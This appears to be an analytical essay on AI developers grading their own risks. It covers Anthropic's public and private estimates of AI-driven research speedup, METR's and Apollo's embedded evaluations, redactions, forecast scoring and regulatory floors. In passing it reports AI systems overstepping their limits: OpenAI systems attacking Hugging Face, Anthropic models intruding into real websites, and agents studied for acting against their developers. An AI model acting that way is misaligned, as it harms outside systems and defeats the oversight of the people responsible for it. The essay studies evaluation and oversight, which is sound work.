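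In its public report in August, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled the pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version was less definite. In that version, Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup of just under two times. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but said that an overall speedup of more than two times seemed plausible.

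METR read the private version and published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) on November 5. METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models of July 15 were low, and found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Zinner reports that METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from the private figures and thought the public version understated it. However, most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July.

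The public statement was therefore defensible, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it was incomplete because readers could not tell that the company's own estimate was so close to 2. Brinsa relays METR's view that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public wording had the effect of selective evidence, but the difference between the two versions does not show why Anthropic chose it.

The same day, METR published METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Its staff estimated that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures behind this conclusion:

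| Way of estimating acceleration | Result |
|---|---|
| Main benchmark estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% confidence interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Range across other reasonable analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration. A threshold of two falls inside both ranges in the table, so an analyst who could choose the method after seeing the results could honestly report a result above or below it. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's public report that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and was giving a personal view.

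Anthropic's position changed in about two weeks. In its original securities filing of October 26, it warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. On November 2 it added that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On November 10 it said it had determined that it met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress rather than on what it had observed from current models.

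One day earlier, Anthropic had said in the system card for Mythos 5.2 that it did not consider the model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since one is about a single model and the other is about the expected course of the company's research.

Anthropic may have been persuaded by METR's findings, by its own forecasts, or by lawyers concerned that investors can sue over a misleading prospectus. A company determined to keep its score low would be unlikely to announce that it had met a threshold. But an announcement does the company little harm if few consequences follow, and Anthropic said it was still "evaluating the implications". It did not disclose which future models it had in mind or how much acceleration it expected from them, so outsiders cannot check the forecast.

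### Fixing the rules first and publishing the reasons

A company has less room to bend its score if it fixes thresholds and methods before it has results. For research acceleration, it could name the capability index, the baseline period, the models to include and the statistical method a year ahead. It might still choose badly, but it would find it harder to choose in its own favour because it would not yet know which method gives the lower figure.

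Fixed thresholds also go out of date, so forbidding changes would leave a company applying tests it knows are poor. A better rule would be to assess the next model under both the old and the new threshold and publish both results. If the results agree, the revision made no difference for that model. If the model crosses only the old threshold, the company should explain the revision so that readers can judge whether its reasons are convincing.

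Critics can use published reasons to find weak arguments, as METR did with Anthropic's staff survey, but not to detect omissions that leave no trace. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic with voluntarily disclosing alarming information in August, but adds the condition "if we presume they are not silently omitting the worst of it". Only someone with access to the unpublished evidence can test that presumption.

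### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The best evidence on independent scorers comes from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where industrial plants hired and paid private auditors to measure their pollution. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) report a two-year experiment there in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. For a random group of plants, they assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and sent others to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year, they also paid auditors for accuracy.

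Under the usual system, auditors systematically reported emissions just below the legal limit when true emissions were typically higher. Under the new system, they were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied, and the plants then cut their pollution. The experiment shows that an outside auditor can be as biased as the company it audits if the company chooses and pays it, but it changed several things at once, so it does not show how much each contributed.

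For AI, repeat measurement would work for capability tests but not for a judgement that catastrophe is "very unlikely". Assigning auditors at random and paying them centrally would still remove their fear of losing a client.

No developer uses such a system, but some assessments already cover several companies. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR examined the risk that AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers. Scoring several companies by one standard makes special treatment for any of them easier to see.

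### What embedded evaluators gain

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, data or staff. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, argues for them in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). Outside testers have traditionally examined a finished model shortly before release, but some of the most serious risks arise earlier, when a company uses a model internally, and depend on the company's monitoring as well as on the model. Apollo says tests of finished models could not have caught an incident in which OpenAI's systems attacked the AI platform Hugging Face, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

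The word "evaluator" covers very different arrangements. For a September evaluation of the model Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic, which could edit the published summary before METR approved it. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed the company's misalignment rating for METR without any embedded access. At OpenAI, the terms appear in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, from a nonprofit laboratory that studies model behaviour:

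| Assessment | Access | Company's power over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on Mythos 5.1 | 212 benchmark scores, a questionnaire, one interview and ten working days with the model | Could edit the text |
| METR on misalignment, October | Anthropic's internal risk report | Could veto or redact the review, but made no redactions |
| METR on research acceleration, November | Eleven weeks at Anthropic, about 15 interviews and internal data | Could redact non-public information |
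| Apollo at OpenAI | Six people for four months, with limits on access | Can request redactions of confidential information |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks with a few models and selected internal tests | Can request redactions, and bars results on internal-only models |

In the November assessment, deeper access let METR find the difference between Anthropic's public and private estimates, which readers of the public report could not have found. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR did not have unrestricted access to internal systems or unreleased models.

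OpenAI's programme gives evaluators less than the "employee-like access" its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, who objects that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to employees and none can read internal messages. These limits matter because employees can tell evaluators what the evaluators have missed. OpenAI replies that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees. Transluce, one of the evaluators, says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

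### Redactions and independence

More access can leave the public with less evidence for each conclusion, because evaluators see material that they cannot publish. Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative in November. It said the information could help other developers move faster, which is a legitimate safety concern as well as a commercial one. METR could publish its main conclusions and say when they depended on redacted evidence, but readers have to trust its judgement on the estimate of twice the pace.

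The best of the new terms limit the damage redactions can do. Apollo's agreement, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), does not let OpenAI request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can disclose that OpenAI declined to confirm something. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can compare them with the published version, though it belongs to the organisation under assessment.

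Control over an assessment's scope can matter as much as control over its text. Midway through METR's work, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided computing power between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed the change but had reached no conclusion on the subject, so readers don't know what the check would have found.

Some critics think METR is too close to Anthropic to judge it. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from AI companies but accepts free use of their models. Gyges also traces $10 million of METR's funding, through another organisation, to a charity whose main donors have invested in Anthropic.

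The most important of these objections is that Anthropic can end METR's access at any time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors that regulators place in banks, but a bank cannot dismiss its regulator. METR concedes that criticising redactions could affect its future access. During the November assessment, one team member discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had the person's work reviewed by a colleague who had no such conflict.

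METR's record counts somewhat against the charge that it protects Anthropic. In May it found that the company's published evidence did not support its rating, and in November it found that the company had understated acceleration. But both times it agreed that the risk was low. A fair evaluator would reach these findings if the risk was low, but so might a friendly one that was reluctant to challenge the most important conclusion. Assessments by evaluators without these ties would help show which explanation is right.

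On balance, an embedded evaluator with imperfect independence is better than none, as long as readers treat the result as evidence rather than certification. The evaluators found discrepancies that outsiders could not have found, and nobody has shown that METR's ties changed a finding. Such an evaluator would still be a poor substitute for an inspector the company cannot remove.

### Scoring forecasts later

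A developer could also publish forecasts that somebody scores once the results are known. It might estimate the chance that a model will reach a given benchmark score by June, or that one of its agents will break into an outside system within six months. A record of low forecasts followed by bad outcomes would reveal bias even if each forecast came with a persuasive argument.

The scoring rule affects how well this works. Under the Brier score, a common rule, the penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who believes the probability is *q* but reports *p* increases their expected penalty by (*p* − *q*)². Honesty is therefore the best policy, but the rule hardly punishes someone who understates a rare event:

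| Belief | Reported forecast | Extra penalty, Brier score | Extra penalty, logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5% | 0.0225 | 0.14 |
| 1% | 0.01% | 0.0001 | 0.036 |

The logarithmic score is a penalty equal to the negative logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes a hundredfold understatement of a rare event much more heavily, so it suits risk assessment better. Neither rule will make a developer forecast honestly if releasing a product a month early is worth more to it than a good forecasting record.

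Someone independent of the developer must also determine which incidents occurred. Anthropic discovered its models' intrusions into real websites only in a later review, so a forecast of few incidents would have seemed more accurate than it was if scored before then. A developer that forecasts few incidents and also controls the search for them has a reason not to search hard.

This is mainly useful for showing whether a developer's forecasts of less severe events are consistently too high or too low. It cannot directly test an estimate of an unprecedented catastrophe.

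### Who decides how much risk is acceptable

A developer that both measures a risk and sets the limit can get a passing result by changing either the measurement or the limit. Koessler and colleagues would have regulators set the limit, because regulators can weigh the interests of people outside the company. A common limit would also remove a cautious company's fear of losing ground to a less cautious one. According to Zinner, Anthropic separates its own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, and says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

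Regulators have interests too. They may want to attract investment or avoid blame for an accident, and they usually know less about a model than the company that built it. They can at least publish a limit before they know which company will exceed it, and voters and courts can challenge them.

Bank regulation shows that stopping companies from setting their own limits is not enough. Regulators wrote the capital rules, but banks supplied the estimates, using their own models. In 2017 the Basel Committee, which sets international banking standards, agreed on a floor in response to doubts about these models. Once it is fully in force, a bank's models cannot reduce its total risk-weighted assets, the figure that determines its required capital, below 72.5% of what the standard method gives. If the standard method gives $100 billion and the bank's models give $50 billion, the regulator counts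 $72.5 billion, so the bank gains nothing by pushing its estimate below that figure.

An AI regulator could set a similar floor with a capability test. Any model that passed the test would need a minimum set of safeguards, however low the developer's own risk score. The developer could use its score to justify more safeguards, but not fewer. The regulator, or an evaluator it appoints, would have to run the test with enough attempts and effort to reveal what the model can do, because a developer that ran it alone could avoid the required safeguards by testing its model badly.
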